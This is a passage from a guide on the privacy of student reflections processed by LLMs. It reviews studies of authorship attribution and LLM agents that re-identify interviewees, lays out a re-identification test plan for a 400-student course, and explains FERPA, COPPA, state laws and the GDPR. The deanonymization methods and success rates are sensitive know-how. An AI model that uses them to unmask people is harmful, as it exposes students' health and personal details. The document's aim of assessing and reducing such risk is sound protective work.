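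One way to grade the rankings is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A text scores 1 if its true author comes first, 1/2 if the author comes second, 1/3 for third place and so on. The MRR is the average score over all the texts. For example, if the true authors of three reflections rank 1st, 4th and 50th, the calculation is:

MRR = (1 + 1/4 + 1/50) / 3 ≈ 0.42

How impressive this is depends on how many candidates there are. If a program put *N* candidates in random order, the expected MRR would be:

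(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*) / *N*

For 400 students, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) expected by chance is about 0.016. The MRR ratio is the actual MRR divided by this chance level. Here it is 0.42 / 0.016, or about 26. A ratio of 1 means the program did no better than chance.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, measured this ratio for real student posts. They mainly wanted to test a way of rewriting posts to make authors harder to recognise, but they first needed to know how recognisable the unmodified posts were. One dataset contained academic questions that students at a large US public university had posted in course forums, and the other contained forum posts from Stanford's open online courses. For both datasets, the attacker had other posts by every candidate. The table gives the MRR ratios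 for three attack methods.

| Attack method | University forums (6,231 candidates) | Stanford online courses (10,626 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to recognise authors | 70 | 200 |
| Neural network trained to compare styles | 10 | 88 |
| Counts of style features | 6 | 15 |

As measured by MRR, the best method ranked the true author about 70 times better than chance in the first dataset and 200 times better in the second. Chance is extremely low with so many candidates, so these ratios correspond to MRRs of only about 0.11 and 0.19. Because each first-place ranking scores 1, the true author can have come first for at most about 11% of the university posts and 19% of the Stanford posts, and the attack would often be better at producing a shortlist than at identifying the author.

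Ratios from groups of different sizes also aren't directly comparable. Among 400 students, an attack that always ranked the true author first would have a ratio of only about 61. An MRR of 0.11 gave a ratio of 70 among 6,231 candidates, but it would give a ratio of between 6 and 7 in the course. Someone who saw only the ratio might wrongly conclude that the smaller group was safer.

The methods in this study may have relied partly on topic rather than style. Students tend to post about the courses they take, so a program can narrow down who wrote a question about enzymes from its subject alone. In a second test, Li and colleagues limited the candidates to students with broadly similar styles. The best method's ratio fell to 9 for the university posts and 13 for the Stanford posts, partly because smaller groups have lower maximum ratios. A program that compared meaning instead of style still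 scored 6.5 and 9.5, so content was clearly helping.

Everyone in the invented course writes about the same readings, so topic is a weaker clue to who wrote a text, but an attacker would have much more writing from each student. The university dataset had 10,074 questions from more than 7,000 students, or fewer than one and a half each on average. Each student in the course writes twelve reflections, as well as forum posts and tutor chats. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

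The attack also requires writing samples with names attached. Classmates and teachers have these because the course forum displays names, but most strangers don't. An outside researcher has them too if the team sends forum posts with names attached alongside the pseudonymised reflections.

### Identifying students from what they describe

Facts in a text can identify the writer even when the style is ordinary. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic redacted some details before publication and says the participants agreed to the release. Like students writing reflections, some of the scientists expressed doubts about their own skills or criticised people they worked with.

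In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an LLM with web search to look for the publications mentioned in the 24 scientist interviews that referred to published work. Li then checked the highest-confidence matches by hand, comparing details such as methods, timelines and team makeup, and found that six interviews matched a publication. Some of these publications were theses, which identified the interviewee because they have only one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

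In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists. These 33 had all talked about their past research. The system named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these identifications correct. They rejected the other two because details in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The nine make up 27% of the 33 scientists and 7% of all 125. The 27% figure applies to people who describe work that others can look up.

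Neither study could confirm its matches, because Anthropic did not publish the participants' names. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and generally counted a match as verified only if at least three of four separate runs produced the same name. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search removes lucky guesses, but a model can also make the same mistake every time.

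#### A test with known answers

To get around this problem, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 artificial interviews about real people. They started with people who had introduced themselves publicly on a question-and-answer forum on Reddit. An LLM then wrote interviews using facts from web pages those people had linked to, and human reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges did no better than chance at telling the interviews from real ones.

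Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five each identified 47–48% of the people. Even without web search, three models identified 15–28% from what they had learned in training alone. Turning off web search would therefore not fully protect someone already well known online.

They then tested whether masking helped. They chose 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the person, and used standard software to mask named entities such as people, places and organisations. The set-ups' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, but at least one still identified the person in 122 of the 143 interviews (85.3%).

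The 85.3% is the share of *already identifiable* interviews that stayed identifiable after masking, not the share of all people whom models can identify in masked text. It shows that masking names leaves much of the identifying information in place. The software changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of the clues were in ordinary wording, such as a description of someone's role, a project and how long it lasted. "Rowing starts at five" is a clue of this kind, and it contains no name for a detector to flag.

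Style and content can also identify someone in combination. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an LLM agent that matched one interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public academic profile. It then used the interviewee's description of their role in a project to work out their likely place in the list of authors. A student who reuses a favourite sentence from a personal website could be traced in a similar way.

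Incorrect matches can do harm too. In AgentDoxx, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. If someone did this with the course's reflections, people could wrongly believe that a student has an eating disorder because another student wrote about theirs.

### Does this apply to students without public profiles?

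All these studies involved people with a public record. Scientists publish papers, and everyone in AgentDoxx had chosen to describe themselves online. Wen and Li warn that their figures don't estimate the risk for the general population. Most first-year students have no publications or professional website, and many school pupils have no public profile.

The AgentDoxx results support this objection. Counting only confident answers, the set-ups correctly identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research area and publications are on public pages, and together they usually identify one person. Actors have public records too, but they share each film credit with a large cast. A typical student has a smaller public record than either.

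The test by d'Entremont and colleagues also suggests that strangers would struggle to identify most people. EU law requires Google to share search data with competitors after taking steps to anonymise it. The researchers listed 98,501 people who had taken part in public activities such as conferences and sports events, built profiles of them from public sources, and tried to find their searches in a sample of the data. Google checked the suspected matches and confirmed that the researchers had found about 93 people, or 0.094% of their targets. Each verified match took an average of three hours' work.

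At that rate, a stranger would expect to identify fewer than one of the 400 students. But search queries are usually short, and this dataset had already been through much more than name removal. A student's reflection on why a whole week went wrong could be much easier to match.

Some students will also be exceptions. A competitive rower may appear in race results, and a student politician in the local news. Others will become easier to find later. Li notes that interviews about unfinished research may become identifiable when the papers come out. Similarly, a student with no public profile at 18 may have a detailed one at 25, when the university could still have the file.

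The objection is much weaker for classmates and teachers, who know the student and so don't need a public profile. A teammate who knows which of the nine rowers goes home every weekend can identify Hanna without "Millbrook" or the club's web page.

Few studies have directly measured how well insiders can identify students, but two results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that conditions in a course make it easier. The first is that their system had higher recall when there were fewer candidates. When it matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. A course has 400 candidates, and a seminar group may have 20.

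How much a person has written also affects how easily they can be identified. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match them up again. At the same precision, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Details build up in the same way when a student's twelve reflections are stored under one code.

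Research on medical records has found the same problem. *Beyond De-Identification* (2025) examined 100 hospital discharge summaries and marked 99 passages about circumstances, such as the details of an accident, that could let witnesses recognise the patient. Student reflections contain similar passages, such as "I fainted during the week 4 presentation", which everyone who was in the room will recognise.

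Insiders may also have more use for what they learn. A stranger gains little from knowing that Hanna looks after her brother, but a coach might leave her out of the boat, and a lecturer might expect less of her. Most published success rates are for identification by strangers, but the course team should give more attention to insiders.

### A test plan for the course

The team can borrow its basic method from the motivated intruder test that d'Entremont and colleagues ran. People try to identify individuals in the data, and someone who knows the answers checks their claims. The team should run the test on the exact file it plans to use, after removing names but before sending it to a provider or researcher.

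The test can expose students, so the team should first get approval from the university's ethics board. As with the inventory, the testers should be people who already have access to the reflections, in this case the course's tutors. One person should hold the key to the codes and tell the testers only whether a guess is right.

1. **List what each kind of reader knows.** *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tested attackers with four levels of background knowledge, and the course can adapt these. A reader might have only the de-identified text, the text plus public web pages, those plus students' other writing, or all of that plus the original reflections. There is no need to test the last level, because a reader with the originals can simply search them. The team should instead list everyone who has that access.

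2. **Decide what counts as failure.** The team should do this before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to move the line. d'Entremont and colleagues set their limit at 0.47% of the people targeted, but that figure depended on their data and on the controls around it. In a course of 400, it would be fewer than two students. A count is easier to apply, for example "no tutor correctly names the writer of a reflection that mentions health, money or safety".

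3. **Calculate unicity for the click log.** A program can do this for all 400 students without anyone reading their text. It should try one to four known times, rounded to the minute, the hour and the date, and repeat the random choices ten times, as Ito and colleagues did. Besides the averages, it should list the students whom a single time or date singles out, since they are the most exposed. If rounding to dates doesn't protect them, the team can remove their rarest events or leave the log out of the export.

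4. **Test writing style.** The team takes one reflection from each student and has an authorship program compare it with the named forum posts from other weeks. Using other weeks makes it harder for the program to rely on topic. The program should run on the university's own computers. The report should give the share of true authors who rank first and in the top ten, as well as the MRR ratio. By chance, these shares would be 0.25% and 2.5%. If 30% of authors make the top ten, a classmate who also knows who rows could probably finish the job.

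5. **Test recognition by insiders.** Two tutors each read the same 60 reflections, from 60 different students, and write down a name whenever they think they know the writer. They also rate each reflection from 1 to 5, using a scale adapted from *Anonpsy* (2026), a study of psychiatric case descriptions. On that scale, 1 or 2 means that the details are too generic for anyone to recall the person, and 3 or more means that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly make the link. The ratings matter because tutors know less than friends do, and may fail to name someone a flatmate would recognise. The team can also ask volunteers to reread their own reflections and mark anything that would give them away to a classmate.

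6. **Test what a stranger could find.** Giving real reflections to an LLM with web search would send students' text to the model's provider and their details to a search engine. AgentDoxx suggests a safer method. A few staff or students can agree to be targets, and the team can write invented reflections that include true details about them. A tester who doesn't know the volunteers then tries to identify them, and records the time taken, the correct matches and the wrong ones.

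If the tutors recognise no one in the 60 reflections, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, or 20 of the 400 students, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the inventory. The tutors could instead read one reflection from every student, which would take each of them about 13 hours at two minutes per reflection, but this would still cover only one of each student's twelve reflections.

To turn the results into a level of risk, d'Entremont and colleagues use a simple formula:

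risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds

Suppose the tutors correctly name the writers of 9 of the 60 reflections, a success rate of 15%. Suppose also that an outside researcher knows the students as well as the tutors do, but has signed a contract and has only a 2% chance of trying to identify a given student. The chance that the researcher identifies that student is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3%. The 2% is a guess, so the team should check whether its decision would change if the true figure were 10%.

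For a tutor who reads the reflections as part of the job, the first probability is effectively 1, because recognizing a student takes no effort beyond reading. The risk therefore stays at 15%, and no contract will reduce it. To lower it, the team would have to change the text, let fewer people who know the students read it, or show tutors only counts for the whole course. It should then repeat the test on the new version, using reflections that the tutors haven't already seen.

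## Meeting United States law

The United States has no single law on the privacy of learner text. The rules depend on who holds the data, how old the students are and where they live. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies whose online services collect personal information from children under 13. State student-privacy laws mostly apply to schools and the companies that supply them. The 400-student course therefore mainly has to comply with FERPA, while the same project with 11-year-olds would have to comply with FERPA, COPPA and state law.

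### What counts as an education record

FERPA covers a whole university if its students pay with federal aid such as Pell Grants, so it applies to nearly every American college. FERPA rights belong to parents until a student turns 18 or starts college. Hanna is in college, so she holds them herself, whatever her age.

The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page gives the regulations in full. Information is an education record if it relates directly to a student and the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains it. Handwriting, video and computer files all count.

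The definition doesn't mention AI, but Hanna's stored reflection clearly fits it. Her chats with the AI tutor almost certainly do too, if the provider stores them under her account on the university's behalf. A chat in her personal ChatGPT account doesn't fit, because nobody keeps it for the university.

Lawyers can still argue about what "maintain" means. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the marks pupils give each other's papers are not education records before the teacher writes them down. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that the Court associated "maintain" with a filing cabinet in a records room or a permanent secure database. A provider that deletes each chat when the student closes the window could argue that it maintains nothing, but that argument would be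 very weak for a tutor that stores twelve weeks of conversations.

Whether FERPA covers a summary written by a model depends partly on whom it describes. "S-217 is falling behind because of caring duties" relates directly to a student if the university can trace S-217 to Hanna, while "31 students mentioned family care" does not relate directly to any one student. FERPA exempts a teacher's private notes only if the teacher uses them as a memory aid and shows them to no one except a temporary substitute, so the exemption does not cover a summary on a shared dashboard.

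Storing the summaries in a separate system probably doesn't exempt them from FERPA either. Some schools kept plans about pupils' gender identity outside the "official student record" and told parents that FERPA did not cover them. In March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Education said that FERPA makes no such distinction. By the same reasoning, a table of AI-generated flags would be an education record even if a school kept it separately.

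Students can inspect their education records within 45 days of asking, and can challenge anything inaccurate. Canvas hides its evaluations of discussion replies from students, but a student at a US university could probably obtain them this way. A student could probably also obtain a false mental health flag like the ones CS-Guide produced in its early runs. The team should be able to retrieve everything stored about one student, including the prompts and the model's answers.

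### Sending records to a provider without consent

FERPA normally requires a student's signed and dated consent before a university discloses PII from education records. Most AI projects rely on an exception that treats an outside company as a "school official". The exception has four conditions:

- The university has determined that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
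- The company performs a service that the university would otherwise use employees for.
- The university directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and does not pass them on without consent or another exception.

The course easily meets the second condition, since teaching staff would otherwise have to read the reflections. Projects are more likely to fail the third, direct control. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to Department guidance, a contract can establish direct control and a company's terms of service sometimes can. But if a lecturer pastes the reflections into a personal chatbot account, the university has no agreement with the company.

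The fourth condition generally prevents a provider from selling identifiable records or reusing them for its own purposes. Training a general-purpose model on Hanna's reflections would serve a different purpose from summarising them for her lecturer. Smaller improvements are harder to classify. A provider could reasonably argue that correcting the tutor's mistakes is part of running the tutor, but it could stretch the same argument to cover a new product. The contract should specify which improvements the university allows.

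Schools sometimes get such promises through other agreements. In November 2026, Anthropic signed one on student privacy with teachers' unions. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that one union's president hopes the safeguards, which are not yet law, will one day be "embedded in law".

### Sharing records for a study

A second exception allows disclosure to organisations that conduct studies for, or on behalf of, schools and universities. The purpose of the study must be to develop or run predictive tests, administer student aid or improve instruction. A written agreement must state the study's purpose, scope and duration and list the information to be shared. The organisation must prevent anyone outside the study from identifying students, and destroy the PII by the date set in the agreement.

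A dispute over voting research shows how uncertain this exception has become. The National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement, based at Tufts University, measures how many students vote. A clearinghouse that holds enrolment data from over 1,000 colleges matches the students to voting records and adds details such as home zip code, major and race. It then removes identifying information and sends the result to the researchers.

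In a letter to university presidents on 5 February, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) described the exception as "narrowly construed" and said that, on its preliminary analysis, the study did not qualify. It also objected to the matching, which combined details that universities may publish with others that they may not, and warned that a university using the study's 2026 data could be found in violation. Tufts University disagrees, and its *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) told participating colleges that the study complies with FERPA by design. However, the university paused its reports while the investigation continued.

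Tufts had argued that FERPA doesn't apply to the data it receives because they are already de-identified. According to Debevoise's *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026), the letter did not address this argument either.

A study of whether AI summaries help lecturers teach is much closer to "improve instruction" than a study of voting is. An outside researcher who wants the same reflections to study loneliness would have a weaker case, and a company that wants them to build a product would have an even weaker one. Until the department explains how it interprets that phrase, the agreement should name a specific teaching question and state how the university will use the answer.

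### When FERPA treats text as de-identified

A university may release records without consent once it has removed all PII and reasonably determined that students are not identifiable. It has to consider whether students could be identified through "single or multiple releases", taking into account other reasonably available information. For the course, the university therefore has to assess the click log and the reflections together if the same recipient could get both.

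PII includes names, student numbers, relatives' names and places of birth. It also includes any detail from which a sensible member of the school community, knowing nothing first-hand about the situation, could be reasonably certain who the student is.

If the team deletes only Hanna's name and student number, her sentence is still PII, because any student on campus could identify her by comparing it with the rowing club's web page. FERPA makes such comparisons easier by letting universities publish students' sports and home addresses as "directory information" after giving notice and a chance to opt out.

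If the team also deletes "Millbrook", nine rowers remain, and an ordinary student couldn't tell which one wrote the sentence. A teammate who knows about Hanna's brother still could, but only through personal knowledge, so the sentence would arguably pass the legal test. If the student newspaper had run a story about a rower who cares for her brother, the sentence would probably fail again.

The legal test is therefore easier to pass than the recognition test with tutors in the previous section, so a lawyer's approval is not evidence that classmates can't identify anyone. The legal test may be getting harder to pass, because LLMs that can search the web arguably make more information "reasonably available" than when the de-identification rule was written in 2008. The regulations do not say how much effort counts as reasonable.

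The definition also covers targeted requests. If a coach asks for "whatever the rower with the sick brother wrote", and the university reasonably believes that the coach knows who the rower is, the reflection is PII even with every identifying detail removed.

FERPA also allows codes such as S-217 in de-identified data released for education research. The code must not come from personal information, and the recipient must not learn how the university generated it. The university can use a random number, but not a scrambled version of Hanna's student number. The rest of the file still has to pass the test.

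Many researchers borrow a simpler rule from medicine. US health privacy law lists 18 identifiers, such as names and exact dates, whose removal generally makes a dataset legally de-identified. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely people use this list outside health care. The list is a useful checklist, but removing all 18 identifiers does not guarantee compliance with FERPA. It does not cover details such as "rowing starts at five", which could help identify a learner. Software may also fail to remove identifiers that are on the list. The same study found 159 names that a standard tool had missed in 1,000 tutoring sessions.

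### Enforcement and possible changes to FERPA

The Supreme Court held in 2002 that students cannot sue a university for violating FERPA. The Department of Education investigates complaints instead, and can withhold or recover federal money. As a result, courts seldom interpret FERPA directly and have left many questions about how it applies to AI unanswered.

The rules may change soon. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) reported in July that the department planned to propose revisions in September, including to the definition of education records and the rules on disclosure to vendors. The firm thought the proposal might let students and parents sue. That change would probably face a legal challenge, given the 2002 decision. EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure* still showed the old disclosure rules on 1 September. Even if the department kept to its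 timetable, a final rule before 2027 would be unusually fast, so a project starting in December 2026 should follow the existing regulations.

AALRR's *Dear Colleague Letter Issued by U.S. Department of Education* (2025) summarises the department's July 2025 letter to schools, which explains when districts may spend federal grants on AI. The letter does not create an exception to FERPA.

### COPPA and services for children under 13

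COPPA applies to commercial websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and to others that actually know they are collecting personal information from them. The duties fall on the company rather than the school. Before collecting a child's information, the company must notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent.

COPPA covers information collected online *from* a child, such as reflections that pupils type into a company's online tutor. It generally doesn't cover text that pupils write on paper and a teacher types up, although FERPA still protects the school's copy.

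The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, published an amended rule in 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. The new requirements apply in full to a project that starts now.

Under one change, a company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably needed for the purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. In its online notice, the company must explain its business need for keeping the information and when it will delete it. A notice with only "We keep chats to improve our services" would not be enough because it gives no deletion date. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, quotes the FTC's warning that companies will be liable if they don't delete the information as required.

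The FTC also said, in the commentary it published with the rule, that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train or develop AI is "not integral to the website or online service". The company must therefore get separate consent from the parent, who can refuse and still let the child use the service. Because the statement is about disclosure to third parties, it doesn't directly settle whether a tutoring company can train its own model on chats it already holds, though the limits on purpose and retention still apply.

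#### When a school can consent for parents

Getting verified consent from every child's parents would be slow, so companies often ask the school to consent instead. FTC guidance permits this if the company uses the information only for an educational purpose that the school has authorised. For example, a school could consent to a tutoring company collecting children's homework questions to answer them, but not to the company selling the chats to an AI developer.

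A school's power to consent on parents' behalf under the COPPA rule rests on FTC guidance rather than on the text of the rule. In 2024 the FTC proposed to write this power into the rule and to let companies use the data to improve the service that the school had authorised. It dropped the proposal from the final version because it expected the Department of Education to amend FERPA first. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the FTC will keep enforcing its existing guidance in the meantime. Lawyers can therefore still disagree about whether a school's consent covers product improvement. A cautious school would bar the provider by contract from using pupils' text to train models.

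### State student-privacy laws

States have passed more detailed laws for schools. California, New York and Illinois all regulate contracts, commercial use and data breaches, but in different ways. The table compares the main provisions for companies that serve schools.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | Student Online Personal Information Protection Act; Education Code section 49073.1 | Education Law section 2-d and its regulations | Student Online Personal Protection Act |
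| Contract | Must keep pupil records under the district's control and limit the company to the uses in the contract | Must include a parents' bill of rights and a security and privacy plan | Must be in writing, and the school must publish information about its agreements |
| Commercial use | No sale of pupils' information, targeted advertising or profiling for non-school purposes | No sale or marketing use, and no use to develop or improve products for students | No sale or rental of pupils' information and no targeted advertising |
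| Breach notice | The contract must explain how families will be told; section 49073.1 sets no number of days | Company tells the school within 7 days; school tells families within 60 | Company tells the school within 30 days; school tells families within 30 |

For generative AI, the biggest difference between California and New York law is whether a company can use students' data to improve its products. California's online privacy act lets a company use pupils' information to develop and improve its own service, unless the school's contract forbids it. New York law prohibits using student data for commercial purposes, and the state's regulations count developing or improving products for students as one. A provider that uses the same terms in both states could therefore comply with California's law but violate New York's.

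These laws cover schools up to grade 12, so they would not normally apply to the university course. The university would still have to follow its state's general law on data breaches.

Newer state laws on AI in schools often require schools to have a policy rather than set new privacy rules. Ohio's 2025 budget law, for example, required every school district to adopt a policy on AI use by 1 July 2026. An Ohio district would need to check the project against its own policy as well as the laws above.

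### What regulators have done to education companies

The FTC's 2023 case against Edmodo shows the limits of relying on schools for consent. Edmodo ran online classrooms where teachers posted assignments and students talked to each other. According to the FTC, the company used children's information for advertising and left schools to get parents' consent without properly explaining what they had to do. It had also kept data on 36 million students, of whom only about a million were still active.

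The order included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay. It also barred the company from requiring children to provide more information than an activity needed. For AI projects, the most important part may be the requirement to delete any models or algorithms Edmodo built with children's information collected without proper consent from parents or schools. A company that trains a model on unlawfully collected chats could therefore have to delete the model as well as the chats.

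Poor security can bring enforcement too. In December 2021 a hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to break into Illuminate Education, which sold software for tracking pupils' progress. The breach exposed information on about 10 million students, including dates of birth and some health details. California, Connecticut and New York settled with the company for a total of $5.1 million in November 2025. The next month the FTC announced a settlement that requires the company to set up a security programme, delete information it doesn't need and follow a public schedule for deleting the rest.

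Both companies had kept information on children long after they needed it. Neither case involved generative AI, but the course could make the same mistake with its six copies of each reflection.

### Applying the rules to the 400-student course

Suppose the university has a contract for its learning platform but not for the LLM. The team probably doesn't need students' consent to have the reflections summarised, but it does need a contract with the LLM's provider before sending any. It would still need one if it removed only the names first. The contract should limit the provider to producing the summaries, forbid training on the text and set a date for deleting it.

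The university must also limit access among its own staff. A lecturer may need to see patterns across the whole course, while a seminar tutor has a legitimate educational interest in at most one group. The university's annual FERPA notice should already define who counts as a school official, and the team should check that the definition covers outside technology companies.

The forum post saying that Tom has been drunk at every meeting is probably an education record about both Tom and its writer, so Tom might be able to inspect the part about him. Hanna's brother and the patient on the hospital ward have no such right, because FERPA protects only students. If hospital residents were taking the course, their status would be debatable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department advised in 1995 that residents are not students under FERPA, and that several courts have since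 disagreed.

If a student tells the tutor "I don't feel safe at home right now", FERPA does not require the team to keep this confidential. When there is an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety, the university may tell anyone who needs to know to protect that person. It must then record the threat and whom it told.

An outside researcher who wants the reflections later would need students' signed consent, a studies agreement or a properly de-identified file. Consent is legally the safest of these, given the department's current view of the studies exception and the difficulty of de-identifying reflections.

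### The same project with 11-year-olds

If the 400 pupils were aged 11, their parents would hold the FERPA rights. They could ask to see their child's reflections, any summaries about the child, and tutor chats, including one in which the child says home is not safe. A parent loses these rights only if a court order, state law or binding document on a matter such as custody specifically removes them. The school therefore needs to decide, before the tutor goes live, who will read such messages and how staff will meet their duty to report suspected abuse.

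The federal government is taking parents' access to school records more seriously. On 2 December 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that schools cannot use FERPA to withhold information about a child's gender identity from parents. Lumpkin (2026) notes in *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* that the opinion isn't binding but indicates the position the department will take in court. In *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the school superintendents' association, reads the opinion as a sign of tougher enforcement.

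The opinion also covers the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), a federal law that governs asking pupils about sensitive subjects such as mental health, religion and family income. The weekly prompt "What held you back this week?" could lead an 11-year-old to write about any of these. It is unclear whether an open-ended writing task counts as a survey under the PPRA, but a questionnaire about how pupils are coping very likely would.

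It is also unclear what the law would then require the school to do for parents. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education described the law as giving parents notice and a chance to opt out of sensitive surveys. In August, K-12 Dive reported a department official's view that some surveys, including mental health screenings, need written consent rather than just an opt-out. The school can avoid most of the problem by asking about the reading instead.

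If pupils type directly into the AI tutor, its provider has to comply with COPPA. The school could consent on parents' behalf to the tutoring and the summaries, but not to the provider selling the chats or giving them to another company to train a model. A school in New York would also need the contract terms in the table, and the provider could not use the chats to improve its products even if parents did not object.

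## Meeting European Union and United Kingdom law

The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU and has since changed some details. Unlike FERPA, the GDPR protects everyone a text identifies, so Hanna's brother, Tom in group 4 and the patient on the ward have rights too. It covers companies and private schools as well as public universities, and people can sue over breaches. A second EU law, the AI Act, restricts certain uses of AI in education.

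Suppose, then, that the 400-student course runs at a public university in an EU country.

### Whether the text is personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his failed exam script. The EU Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. A model's comments on Hanna's reflection would almost certainly be her personal data for the same reason.

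Data protection law still covers the reflection after her name is replaced with S-217. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by any means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Whether a person is identifiable can therefore change as technology improves. LLM searches like Li's now cost so little that it is hard to argue that expense makes them unlikely.

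The university holds the key to the codes, so the reflections are clearly personal data for the university. It is less clear whether they are personal data for a provider that never sees the key. The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for written comments. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Its privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte, so several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions.

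The court held that a personal opinion by nature relates to its author, which would cover practically every reflection. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments would be anonymous to Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking other information. But the SRB still had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the sender can identify them when it collects the data. The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions that uses the same definition of personal data.

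The course's privacy notice therefore has to disclose that the reflections go to an LLM provider, even if the provider can't identify anyone. The provider probably can identify some students, because a few hundred people writing about their lives will include many details as revealing as Hanna's. The team should treat coded reflections as personal data for the provider too, unless a re-identification test gives strong evidence that they aren't.

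The European Commission tried to narrow the definition in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* explains that organisations might then have used coded data to train AI, or sent them abroad, without restriction if the recipient couldn't reasonably identify anyone. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the change. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.)

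The member states rejected it too. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced their negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. In *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, Tar (2026) described a September draft under which coded data would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the individual. That would come close to writing the SRB ruling into law. But in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported on 22 October that the European Parliament had not yet agreed a position, so final negotiations could not begin. A project starting in December 2026 should follow the existing GDPR.

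#### When a trained model is personal data

If the team fine-tunes a model on the reflections, the model itself may be personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that LLMs don't store personal data. The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, published that December, partly because models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use the model to identify people in the training data or obtain their data by querying it. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and the developer needs documents and test results to support any claim of anonymity. If the model is not anonymous, sharing it with another university means sharing students' data, and a student could ask to have their data erased from it.

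Under the opinion, even organisations that only use someone else's model should check, in proportion to the risk, whether its developer trained it unlawfully. A university can't audit a large AI company's training data, but it can check what the company has published and whether a regulator has ruled against the model.

### Choosing a lawful basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. For a public university or school, the best fit is usually "public task", which covers work the law assigns to the institution. Summarising reflections to improve teaching can qualify if the law establishing the university makes teaching one of its functions.

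The public task basis covers only processing that is necessary for the task. If the lecturer needs to know which reading confused people, the team will struggle to justify sending the forum posts about Tom's drinking.

Companies often rely on the legal basis of "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Private universities can use this basis too, but public authorities can't use it for their official tasks. Consent is a weak basis for ordinary teaching because students may not feel free to refuse someone who marks their work.

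### Sensitive details that students volunteer

Article 9 gives extra protection to information about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. To process any of these, an organisation needs both a lawful basis and one of the exceptions listed in the article. Hanna's caring duties don't fall into any of these categories, but the statement "I've been off my medication since September" is health data.

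The Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In 2022, it held that the article covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A false mental health flag, like those CS-Guide produced in early runs, would therefore count as health data even if the student isn't ill.

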